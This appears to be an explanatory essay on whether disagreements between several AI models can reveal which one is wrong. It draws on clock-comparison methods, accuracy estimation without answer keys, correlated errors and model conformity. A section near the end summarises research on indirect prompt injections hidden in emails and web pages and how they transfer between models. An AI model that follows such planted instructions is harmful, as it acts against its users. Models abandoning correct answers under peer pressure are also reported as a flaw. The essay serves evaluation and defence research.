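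*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) lists three ways to handle a tie: report that there is no consensus, ask more models until one answer leads, or choose one of the leading answers at random. *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (2025) reports an experiment with three models in which breaking ties by calibrated confidence worked better than breaking them at random. Calibration adjusts a model's confidence scores to match how often it is right.

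*LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (Pluzhnikov, Satpute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which three models extracted individual reviews from scanned volumes for zbMATH Open, a database of mathematical literature. If at least two outputs matched, the system accepted that text. Otherwise, it used the output of the model that had done best in earlier tests.

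On 478 test documents, the models were right 96.2%, 93.7% and 93.1% of the time on their own, and the vote was right 97.5% of the time. The best model made 18 errors and the vote made 12. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right at least 99% of the time and made about four errors. Pluzhnikov and colleagues then ran the system on about 811,000 documents, and the vote replaced the best model's output in 3.4% of them.

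### How often five models split

Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking service, has measured how often leading models give different verdicts on the same claim. For version 1.1 of the study, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave five models 1,000 claims that users had submitted to the service since May 2026. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5, all with web search. Each had to choose True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. For 997 claims, all five returned a usable verdict:

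| Verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 365 | 37% |
| Four the same | 246 | 25% |
| Three the same | 274 | 27% |
| No three the same | 112 | 11% |

A plain majority vote would therefore have produced no verdict on about one claim in nine. Nobody had established the correct verdicts, so we can't tell from the study how often the majority was right. But if only one label is correct for each claim, at least one model was wrong on 63% of the claims. The fewest possible errors in each row add up to 1,130 of the 4,985 verdicts, so the models' average accuracy was at most 77%.

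Many of these disagreements were small. On 40% of the claims, the verdicts were no more than one step apart, such as True and Mostly True. On 23% they were at least two steps apart, and on 3% one model chose True while another chose False. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the example of the claim that slavery is illegal in every country. One model chose True, two chose Mostly True and two chose False, so no label had a majority. If True and Mostly True had counted as the same answer, that answer would have won by three votes to two.

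The models' confidence scores would have been a poor way to break such ties. Gemini rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of the claims and Claude on only 18%, so choosing the verdict with the highest score would often have meant choosing Gemini's. The scores were more useful for the whole panel. When all five models rated their confidence at least 9, their verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims.

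The study has other limits besides the missing answers. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that one model isn't enough to check a fact. Jordanov and colleagues ran each model only once per claim, though the same model might have answered differently a second time. Claude Fable 5 also failed to return a valid verdict on 145 claims, so the researchers tried an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on those and counted its verdicts as Fable's.

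How often a user needs a third model also depends on which two they start with. In the study, Gemini and Grok gave the same verdict on 76% of the claims, so a user who started with them would have needed a third model for the other 24%. Gemini and Sonar agreed on only 49%, so a user who started with that pair would have needed one for 51%.

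## Can a record of many disagreements show which model is worse?

In the Lenz study, Gemini agreed with Grok far more often than with Sonar. Agreement rates like these give some information about accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Good models tend to agree with one another because they tend to give the right answer, while a model that is often wrong agrees less with all of them. If at least three models make independent errors, their agreement rates can be enough to work out how accurate each one is. But if the errors aren't independent, the same calculation can identify the wrong model as the worst, with no sign of the mistake.

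### Three clocks

The method comes from timekeeping. A laboratory has no perfect clock to test its clocks against, so it can only compare them with one another. It measures a clock's unsteadiness by its *variance*, the average squared size of its random fluctuations. If two clocks fluctuate independently, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances.

Suppose the difference between clocks A and B has a variance of 5. The two clocks' variances add up to 5, but they could be 1 and 4, 4 and 1, or 2.5 each. Comparing the same pair for another year would measure the sum more precisely but wouldn't show how much each clock contributes.

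A third clock supplies two more sums. Say the variance is 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C. Adding the two figures that involve A counts A's variance twice and the other two clocks' variances once each. Subtracting the figure for B and C leaves twice A's variance:

variance of A = (5 + 10 − 13) / 2 = 1

The same steps give 4 for B and 9 for C, so A is the steadiest clock and C is the least steady. Engineers call this method the three-cornered hat.

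*A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator* (Gray and Allan, 1974) showed that the method works even if the comparison clocks are worse than the one being measured. Gray and Allan simulated eight caesium clocks, one of them about ten times steadier from day to day than the other seven. Their program used only the time differences between pairs of clocks. It estimated the best clock's stability from all 21 groups of three that included that clock, giving more weight to groups of steadier clocks. The estimate was very close to the true value.

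Noise from the other clocks doesn't bias the estimates, but it makes them less certain. In the simulation, it added about the same uncertainty to all eight estimates, which matters most for the best clock because its own variance is very small. That clock's estimate can come out negative by chance, although a true variance can't be below zero.

This is why the method needs a long record. Suppose a laboratory makes only one comparison, in which clock B has moved 1 unit relative to A, and C has moved 3. The squared differences are 1 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 4 for B and C, so the formula gives B a variance of −2. With a single comparison, the clock in the middle always gets a negative variance. Lantz, Calosso and colleagues (2019), in *KLTS*, developed a way to calculate a range of plausible values for each clock when the data are this scarce, with a central estimate that is always positive.

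### Three models

A similar calculation works for yes-or-no questions. Assume that the models' errors are independent and that each model is as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no. Two models agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂,

agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

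2*p* − 1 is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. Suppose the first and second models agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 respectively. Multiplying the two values that involve the first model and dividing by the other gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is (2*p*₁ − 1)². So 2*p*₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the first model is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for the second and 70% for the third. Taking logarithms would turn the products into sums, making the calculation the same as for the clocks.

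A longer list of disagreements between only two models doesn't help show which is worse, because their agreement rate gives one equation with two unknowns, the accuracy of each model. An agreement rate of 74% fits one model that is 90% accurate and another that is 80% accurate, in either order. It also fits two models that are each about 85% accurate, or a perfect model and one that is 74% accurate.

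The third model can be weaker than both models it helps to compare. In the example, the first two models disagree on 260 of 1,000 questions. The first is right on 180 of those and the second on 80. The third model, which is right only 70% of the time, agrees with the first on 150 and with the second on 110. Its answer to any single question is unreliable, but its answers to all 260 together show which of the two is usually right.

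A short record can mislead, though. Over 100 questions the expected split is only 15 to 11, and there is about a one in four chance that the third model will agree with the worse model at least as often as with the better one. With 1,000 questions, the estimate for the 90% model is typically off by about two and a half percentage points, compared with about one if the user marked the same questions against an answer key. To be equally precise without a key, the user would need about seven times as many questions. For the 70% model, the user would need less than twice as many, so the best model is the hardest to measure, as the best clock was.

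The equations also have a second solution. Models that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same agreement rates, because reversing every answer doesn't change which models agree. To rule this out, the user has to assume that most of the models do better than chance. This is fair for ordinary questions, but not for a set of trick questions or popular misconceptions that most models get wrong. On such a set, the method would rank the models in reverse order.

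A simpler approach is to mark each model against the majority answer. In this example, the models would score 89%, 85% and 77%. The order is right, but the gaps are too small, because a weak model's vote sometimes helps create the majority it is marked against.

### When a model is better at one label than the other

Many AI judges don't fit the assumption of equal accuracy on both answers. Suppose three judges mark answers as good or bad, and half of the answers are good. Each judge recognises 90% of the good answers but only 50% of the bad ones, so each is 70% accurate overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they are often wrong together because all three are less accurate on bad answers. Any two judges are both wrong on 13% of the answers, while multiplying their overall error rates would give 9%. Any two agree on 66% of the answers, so the formula above would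 put their accuracy at 78% instead of 70%.

In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) found this mistake in an earlier method by Platanios and colleagues, who also calculated each classifier's error rate from three agreement rates. They assumed that if two classifiers' errors are independent, the chance of both being wrong is the product of their overall error rates. This can fail when accuracy differs by label, as the example of the three judges shows.

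*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) gives a method that allows the judges' accuracies to differ. It records each verdict of good as +1 and each verdict of bad as −1, and uses the *covariance* between two judges, which measures how much their verdicts rise and fall together. The covariance is the average, over all answers, of the product of the two judges' verdicts, minus the product of their average verdicts.

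In the example, the average product of two judges' verdicts is 0.32 and each judge's average verdict is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.32 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If half of the answers are good, the covariance equals (2*π*₁ − 1)(2*π*₂ − 1), where *π* is a judge's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on good answers and on bad ones. Because the three judges are equally good, 2*π* − 1 is the square root of 0.16, or 0.4. This gives a *π* of 70%, which is correct.

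The average verdict then shows how the 70% divides between the two labels. These judges lean towards good, with an average of 0.4, so they must do better on good answers than on bad ones:

- accuracy on good answers = (1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 90%
- accuracy on bad answers = (1 − 0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 50%

If the share of good answers is unknown, Jaffe and colleagues can also estimate it from how the verdicts of three judges at a time vary together. This requires the judges' errors to be independent in groups of three as well as in pairs. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of items grows, with the typical error halving each time that number quadruples. The results can also provide the weights for a weighted vote when there is no answer key.

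More than half of the judges must still have a balanced accuracy above 50%, because the upside-down solution also fits the verdicts. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) solves the case of three independent judges exactly, using only how often each of the eight possible combinations of verdicts occurs, but this leaves two candidate answers. Here the other candidate would be judges that recognise half of the good answers and a tenth of the bad ones. Jaffe and colleagues prove that, with more than two labels, the verdicts of single judges and pairs of judges, which their method uses, aren't enough in general to work out how often each judge mistakes each label for each of the others.

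### Ranking language models in groups of three

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first paper to use groups of three to rank language models without reference answers. The method is based on the idea that an expert and a reasonably knowledgeable person can both recognise a novice. Each model judges the other two, and the one that both of its peers rank lower counts as the worst of the three.

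A model can act as a judge without giving an opinion. In most of the tests, a program measured which of the other two outputs was closer to the judge's own. In the paper's example, three models answer five questions and get 80%, 60% and 40% right. The weakest model gives the same answer as the first on two questions and the same answer as the second on one. The two stronger models agree with each other more often than either agrees with the weakest, so both rank it last.

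They also prove a condition under which this must work. Suppose the two better models are right 90% and 80% of the time. Their errors cover at most 30% of the questions, so they are both right, and therefore agree, on at least 70%. The worst model can agree with either of them only where both are right or where both give the same wrong answer. If *m* is the largest share of questions on which any two models give the same wrong answer, the worst model agrees with each of the others on at most *a*₃ + *m* of the questions, where *a*₃ is its accuracy. Both of the better models are therefore certain to rank it last if

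*a*₃ < *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1 − *m*

With *m* at 5%, the worst model must be right less than 65% of the time. This condition assumes only that identical wrong answers are rare, not that errors are independent, but it requires a large gap in accuracy. If the better two models are right 70% and 60% of the time, the third must be below 30% even when no two models ever share a wrong answer. The method often works even when the condition isn't met. The 90%, 80% and 70% models from the earlier example don't meet it, but the method would still rank the third last because it agrees least with the others.

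To rank a longer list, Dhurandhar and colleagues use two procedures. The greedy procedure removes the worst of three models, brings in the next from the list and repeats until two are left, then does the same with the models it removed. The full procedure compares every possible group of three and gives each model a reputation based on how often it wins. Models with better reputations then count for more as judges in the next round, and the rounds repeat until the scores settle.

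Their largest test used 40 models' summaries of news articles from two datasets. They compared the resulting rankings with one based on human-written reference summaries, using a measure that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and gives most weight to the top of the list. With 3,000 articles, the full procedure scored 0.89 on one dataset and 0.88 on the other, and the greedy one scored almost as high. A baseline that compared each summary with the word pairs most common across all the models scored 0.81 and 0.79.

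These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the judges and the reference ranking both measured closeness by counting shared pairs of words. The test shows that the method can recover a word-pair ranking without the reference summaries. A reader might rank the summaries differently, and Dhurandhar and colleagues themselves call the measure imperfect.

They also simulated multiple-choice tests. The full procedure scored 0.98 when the best model was 90% accurate and 0.69 when the best model was 30% accurate. Marking every model against the most common answer did about as well in both cases, so groups of three add little where answers are easy to compare. Groups of three were more useful when the comparison was sometimes wrong.

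All the procedures did very badly when there were few possible answers. Dhurandhar and colleagues explain that a weak model that wrongly answers no will favour another that answers no. But the best of the 25 models in this test was only 50% accurate, so on yes-or-no questions none of them beat chance. In that situation, ranking models by agreement puts worse models above better ones. The failure may therefore have more to do with the models' low accuracy than with the number of options.

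The last test used real human preferences, but it was small. Three annotators chose the best of four chatbots' responses to 100 prompts. The full procedure ranked the same chatbots first and last as the annotators did, but swapped the middle two.

### Estimating the judges and the models together

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, replaced the reputation scores with a statistical model. They object that the scores are a rule of thumb, which can't show whether a difference between two models is larger than chance would produce. In their framework each model has a quality score *s* and each judge has a sensitivity *γ* (gamma). The probability that a judge prefers model *i* to model *j* is

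1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

If one model's score is 1 higher than another's, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 only 62% of the time. A judge with a sensitivity near zero chooses almost at random. A program finds the scores and sensitivities that make the recorded preferences most probable, so it estimates how reliable each judge is while it ranks the models. On several public benchmarks, this method agreed better with human preferences than treating all judges alike.

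Xu and colleagues also ran simulations in which judges differed in reliability but the ranking method treated them as equally reliable. The method's 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true score 95% of the time, contained it less and less often as the number of comparisons grew. The estimates were biased, so more data only narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

Their framework still requires trusting the judges as a group. Reversing every quality score and every sensitivity would fit the data equally well, so they require all sensitivities to be positive. They also warn that sensitivity is relative to the ranking the program has learned and doesn't measure whether a judge is objectively correct. If every judge preferred longer answers, the program would count length as part of quality, and the judge that favored length most consistently could get the highest sensitivity.

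### What correlated errors do to the estimates

Return to clocks A, B and C, whose true variances are 1, 4 and 9. Suppose B and C stand in the same room and temperature changes push them in the same direction. They now have a positive covariance, and the variance of the difference between them falls by twice that amount. The three-cornered hat adds the covariance to its estimate for A and subtracts it from those for B and C:

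| Covariance of B and C | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | −1 | 4 |

With a covariance of 3, the method makes B look like the best clock, although its true variance is four times A's. All three estimates are possible variances, so the laboratory sees no sign of the error. A stronger correlation is less dangerous because the laboratory can detect the problem. A covariance of 5, for example, gives B a negative estimated variance, which is impossible.

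This happens with real clocks. In *Characterization of Frequency Standard Instability by Estimation of Their Covariance Matrix*, Tavella and Premoli analysed a year of daily readings from three caesium clocks in Turin. All three variances came out positive when they measured stability over periods of up to ten days, but one was negative over periods of 30 days or more. *Estimating the stability of N clocks with correlations* (2000) warns of the same problem and applies a related remedy to clocks at the U.S. Naval Observatory.

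Tavella and Premoli point out that without the assumption of independence, there are three equations and six unknowns: three variances and three covariances. They choose the mathematically possible solution with the least overall correlation, which eliminates negative variances. But if the ordinary method gives three positive variances, theirs gives the same values, so B would also come out as the best clock in the table's second row.

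Models can mislead the calculation in the same way. Take the 90%, 80% and 70% models again, and suppose the second and third share some of their errors, perhaps because one company trained both. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 6% of questions. The table shows what happens to the estimates if they are both wrong more often and nothing else changes:

| Second and third both wrong | Estimate for first | Estimate for second | Estimate for third |
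|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 14% | 76% | 96% | 81% |
| 18% | 73% | 102% | 85% |

At 14%, the best model looks like the worst, and every figure is believable. At 18%, the problem is visible because one accuracy comes out at 102%, which is impossible. A correlation of just over 0.1 between the two models' errors is enough to put the second ahead of the first, but impossible values appear only when the correlation reaches almost 0.6. Average correlations measured among panels of AI judges fall between those two correlations, at 0.21 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

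Correlated errors affect the ranking less if all the models share errors to the same degree. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the estimates in this example would be 90%, 86% and 77%. The estimates for the two weaker models are too high, but the order is right. The ranking is most likely to be wrong when two of the models resemble each other more than they resemble the third, as two versions of the same model might.

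In a study of three-judge evaluation on three standard datasets, Corrada-Emmanuel discarded groups of classifiers that produced impossible estimates, reasoning that their errors must be too correlated. Some of the remaining groups gave estimates within about one percentage point of the truth, but he reports that even small correlations remain difficult to handle. He prefers this method to marking by majority vote, which gives believable marks no matter how badly its assumptions fail. His no-knowledge alarm needs no assumption about correlation, but it doesn't identify the worse model.

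An error common to all the clocks, like the one FitzRoy suspected on *Beagle*, doesn't change the differences between them, so comparing them can't reveal it. Lau, Pollarolo and Mena-Parra (2026) met this problem in *SimpleClock* when they tested three low-cost clocks for astronomy on a roof in Toronto. The clocks correct themselves using navigation satellites, so a satellite error or an atmospheric delay can shift all three. To reduce shared errors, the team made two of the clocks rely on largely different satellites, but this left each clock with fewer satellites.

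When Lau and colleagues lifted the restriction in one operating mode, the measured instability fell by 63%. Part of that drop was probably a real improvement from using more satellites, but part may have come from shared errors cancelling out. Comparing the clocks with one another couldn't separate the two effects. They conclude that measuring common errors requires an independent reference.

### Checking some of the answers

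For AI models, the independent reference can be a set of questions with known answers. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that something of this kind is necessary if the models' errors may depend on one another in any way. The paper considers models that label items yes or no, and shows that the true share of yes items could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the labels are. This is because any record of labels could have come from models whose answers are unrelated to the truth and agree only because the models share the same tendencies. Assuming that the models are no more likely to label an item yes when the truth is no than when it is yes doesn't help, because models whose answers are unrelated to the truth also meet that condition.

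Checked items can narrow the range even if we don't assume independence. Suppose a panel labels 30% of items yes, and a test on items with known labels has shown that it correctly labels at least 90% of yes items and at least 90% of no items. If *θ* (theta) is the share of items that are truly yes, the panel labels at least 0.9*θ* of all items yes, so *θ* can't be more than 0.3/0.9, or 33%. The panel also wrongly labels at most a tenth of the no items yes, so 0.3 can't be more than *θ* + 0.1(1 − *θ*), and *θ* must be at least 0.2/0.9, or 22%.

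Chen and colleagues recommend recording which model gave each answer instead of only counting votes. When they used three models to label toxic comments, setting separate accuracy limits for each model gave a range about half as wide as using the vote count did.

A user can find out which of two models is worse by checking only questions on which they disagree. When the models give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, both are right or both are wrong, so the whole difference in their accuracy comes from their disagreements. If one model is 90% accurate, the other is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 26% of questions, and the better model is right in about 69% of those. If a reliable arbiter checks 50 disagreements chosen at random, the better model is expected to be right in about 35 and the worse one in about 15, and the worse model has less than a 1% chance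 of coming out ahead. The comparison needs no third model, and correlated errors don't bias it, because questions that both models get wrong lower both accuracies equally.

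## How do model errors differ from clock errors?

A chronometer shows roughly the right time, tends to keep the same fault for months and isn't affected by the reading on the clock beside it. A user can't assume any of this about an AI model, and each difference changes what the chronometer rule implies.

### Two clocks have an average

Two working chronometers rarely agree to the second. If they differ by a few seconds, the navigator can average them, and the result is typically closer to the true time than a single reading. Suppose the two errors are independent and each has a variance of *σ*². The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is (*σ*² + *σ*²)/4, or *σ*²/2, and its typical size is *σ*/√2. If each clock is typically off by 10 seconds, the average is typically off by about 7.

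Even a poor second clock helps if the navigator gives it less weight. If one clock has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 4, a plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better clock alone. Giving the better clock four-fifths of the weight lowers the variance to 0.8. But with yes-or-no answers, adding a weaker model never improves on the better model's accuracy unless the user knows which kinds of question the weaker model is good at.

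Averaging two clocks helps little when one has a large fault. If one clock is right and the other has jumped by five minutes, the average is wrong by two and a half minutes, or more than half a degree of longitude. The chronometer rule makes sense for faults of this size, but two clocks are better than one when the errors are small and random.

Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged, and averaging numerical answers often isn't useful either. If one model counts seven mugs in a photograph and another counts eight, the average of 7.5 is certainly wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a test made of questions that people find easy, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report that about 40% of the failures they examined were off by one or had a single wrong element. Such answers are still wrong, whereas a clock that is off by one second is almost right. Averaging works better when models estimate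 something that can take any value, such as the probability of rain.

### A clock's fault lasts longer

George Coleman, who taught navigation to East India Company officers, recorded how chronometers' rates changed between shore and sea. His table appears at the end of *On the Errors in Longitude as Determined by Chronometers at Sea* (Fisher, 1820). A clock made by Arnold ran 1.3 to 1.6 seconds a day faster at sea than on shore on each of three voyages in the same ship. Beside another clock, Coleman wrote "No reliance on this Chronometer at any time". A captain who knew this could subtract the extra gain from the first clock and ignore the second for the rest of the voyage, so one good check against the sky could settle many later disagreements between the clocks.

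A model's errors depend much more on the question and its wording. *Humanity's First Exam* has 136 groups of four closely related questions, each made up of an original and three variants. The variants change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Kelly and colleagues put all 544 questions to 18 models, six times each, and calculated two kinds of score:

- On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly.
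- When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, the same five models averaged 86%.

When one of the 12 best models made any error in a group of four variants of a question, it usually made errors on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. This happened in 61% to 85% of such groups, depending on the model.

The scores also show that one failure only weakly predicts another. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on all four tries for 93.8% of the questions. If its failures within a group had been independent, it would have passed 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of the groups. It passed 80.5%, only slightly more. An arbiter who finds that a model misread one picture therefore learns little about whether it will misread a slightly different one.

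Sometimes a model is wrong because the question is hard. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11 in 324. If two models disagreed on that variant, we could infer little about how good the wrong one was, because most of the models failed that variant too.

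Reading a clock twice within a minute gives the same information, but asking a model the same question twice can give different answers. On average, about half of the models' shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half came from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking the same model again can expose only the second kind of error.

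Some weaknesses do last, and they tend to depend on the type of question. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 45 percentage points lower on the stricter measure when questions included an image, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 8 points lower. A user who knows this can give Haiku's answers less weight on image questions without distrusting its arithmetic. Such a pattern is the closest thing a model has to a chronometer's known rate, but it can go out of date without warning. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash were already going to a newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, before Kelly and colleagues ran their tests.

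These failure rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The comparison between a question and its variants is more useful here than the rates.

### Questions with more than one good answer

At any moment there is one correct Greenwich time. Working clocks can still disagree, as they did when some operators smeared a leap second and others didn't, but agreeing on a convention fixes this. By contrast, many questions for AI models have no single correct answer, and others turn out to be badly written.

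Questions carefully written to have one simple answer can still be flawed. Kelly and colleagues checked 251 groups of questions for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variants that had changed the task. At least three out of four people had solved the original question in each group, but the researchers still had to discard 115 groups (46%). Two models can give different but reasonable answers to an ambiguous question, and a wrong reference answer can lower the better model's score.

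Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six current models on questions that allow several answers. They asked each model to fill in the missing word in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. One sentence says that a café's soup looked plain but was surprisingly something, where "delicious" and "flavourful" fit equally well. In 26 of the 60 combinations of model and sentence, the model gave at least two different words, each on five or more tries. In these cases the model disagreed with itself, although it wouldn't be fair to call either word an error.

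When a question has more than one good answer, two models can disagree without either being wrong. Their disagreement is therefore a less reliable sign of error than a mismatch between two chronometers. The two 90% models disagree on 180 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and in each case one of them is wrong. If we add 100 questions with two equally good answers and each model picks one at random, the user gets about 50 more disagreements to check, none of which contains an error.

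### When one model sees another's answer

Unlike a chronometer, which keeps the same time whatever other chronometers show, an AI model may change its answer after reading another model's. Psychologists call this conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments on it in the 1950s, people gave answers they could see were wrong because everyone else in the room had given them.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured it in 23 models whose weights are public. Each model first answered alone. On the questions it got right, they asked again after telling it that one or more other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the model switched to that answer:

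| Type of question | One wrong peer | Four wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Difficult science, multiple choice | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| Recalling a fact, no options given | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Even the smallest of these figures matters for a pair of models. In the earlier example of two 90% models with independent errors, the first is wrong and the second is right on 90 questions out of 1,000, so comparing their answers reveals the error. If the second model is shown the first one's answer and switches to it 11.2% of the time, the comparison misses about 10 of these errors, and false agreements double from 10 to 20. At 42.5%, false agreements rise to about 48, so the comparison misses nearly half of the first model's errors.

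Some of the models' original answers were lucky guesses, which they changed easily. But even when Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that the models had kept when one peer was wrong, the models changed 15% of them on general knowledge and 34% on difficult science when four peers were wrong. They changed their answers most often on facts they couldn't work out, such as numbers and dates.

Telling a model to stand firm can make it less likely to accept a valid correction. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model that was wrong accepted a correct answer from its peers. The best published method for resisting pressure preserved 7.9 percentage points more of the correct answers on general knowledge, but made models 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction. Asking the model to reason before answering improved both figures on subjects where it could usually derive the answer.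 On difficult science and factual recall, reasoning had the same trade-off as the other methods.

Larger commercial models conform too, but how much depends on the answer the others gave. In a second part of their experiment, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou made each model choose between two words for the gap, after telling it that the other participants had all picked the word it favoured less. If the model sometimes chose that word anyway, the word's share rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. With ten participants, a word the model had never offered gained 30 points if its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite, and nothing if its meaning was far away. This suggests that a second model is more likely to adopt a plausible wrong answer than an absurd one.

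Conformity can also remove disagreements from a larger panel without making it much more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On 291 pieces, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no model dissented on any of them. Shu had to drop pieces for which any model's output became unreadable, and many of those were contested, so the remaining 291 were easier than average.

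Unanimity also rose when Shu asked the judges to take a second look without showing them anyone else's verdicts, from 43% to 84% on a slightly smaller set. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the effect of reconsidering from the effect of seeing another model's answer, using the older model GPT-4o. On one set of questions, GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers when it only reconsidered them. Of the answers that stayed the same on reconsideration, 29% changed to another model's answer when GPT-4o could see it.

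Hiding the source of a wrong answer may not stop models from adopting it. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), repeating a wrong answer swayed models 92% of the time when no speaker was named and 51% of the time when it came from one named speaker. The models that switched were also confident in the wrong answer. They had given it a probability of only 6% at first, and the pressure raised that by 79 percentage points on average. A user who saw only the final answer and its confidence could not tell that the model had switched.

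Two models can therefore serve as two clocks only if the user records both answers before either model sees the other's. A model that checks the other's answer can still find mistakes, but its approval is weaker evidence than if it had reached the same answer separately.

### Inputs designed to fool models

Bad weather disturbs a ship's clocks by chance, but a person can write a document or alter an image specifically to mislead an AI model. The same input may mislead a second model, in which case the calculation for independent errors no longer applies. Two models that are each 90% accurate may both be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but an attacker who finds an input that misleads both can use it repeatedly.

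Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition to find hidden instructions that would fool 13 models released by the end of 2025. The instructions were in material that the models read while working for a user, such as emails and web pages. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful instructions on all the models. Those that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also fooled the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Instructions that had worked on the weaker models rarely worked on the strongest ones.

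An input that fools the stronger model in a pair will therefore often fool the weaker one too, and comparing them may not reveal the error. If it fools only the weaker model, the two will behave differently and the user can see that something is wrong. However, the figure for Opus is based on only 44 inputs, and participants could adapt inputs that had worked on one model for use on others, which may have increased the overlap.

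Inputs that a program has tuned to one model carry over to others much less well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that text tuned on a small Qwen model still worked about a quarter to a third of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), images altered to make a safety filter reject them succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on the filter they were made for, but at most 3.7% of the time on others, because the filters used different components to process images. Comparing two unrelated models is therefore a good way to detect this kind of attack, and works better than comparing two from the same family.

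### Nine chronometers that ran fast together

Clocks, like models, can share errors. In 1818 the Royal Navy sent two ships, the *Dorothea* and the *Trent*, towards the North Pole under Captain David Buchan. George Fisher, the expedition's astronomer, described in an 1820 paper what happened to its nine chronometers, five on the *Dorothea* and four on the *Trent*.

Soon after the ships reached Spitsbergen, the *Dorothea*'s chronometers were running faster than they had when officers measured their rates in London. A fast clock makes a place seem too far west, and observations of the moon showed that the land was further east than the chronometers indicated. The error was also growing. On 21 June the chronometers gave a longitude of 10°35′ east for a headland called Cloven Cliff. On 31 July they gave 10°16′, about a third of a degree further west. That shift over 40 days corresponds to an extra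 gain of about two seconds a day.

In August the crews took all nine chronometers ashore, where Fisher had an observatory, and the acceleration stopped. A chronometer by Baird had been losing 3.4 seconds a day on the ship. It lost 18.2 seconds a day on land, and 6.5 when it was back on board. Fisher estimated each clock's average daily rate at sea and compared it with the average of its shore rates in England and Spitsbergen. Five of the nine are shown here, in seconds a day, with a plus sign for gaining and a minus sign for losing:

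| Maker | At sea | On shore | Change at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold | +7.3 | −2.5 | +9.8 |
| Baird | +2.2 | −5.2 | +7.4 |
| Pennington | +5.8 | −0.6 | +6.4 |
| Arnold (another) | −1.5 | −5.2 | +3.7 |
| Earnshaw | −0.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 |

All nine clocks ran faster at sea, by an average of about five seconds a day. If each had been equally likely to speed up or slow down, all nine would have changed in the same direction about once in 256 voyages. Averaging them would have reduced their individual errors but not the shared one. After a month, a navigator who used the shore rates and averaged all nine clocks would have been wrong by more than two and a half minutes of time, or about two-thirds of a degree of longitude.

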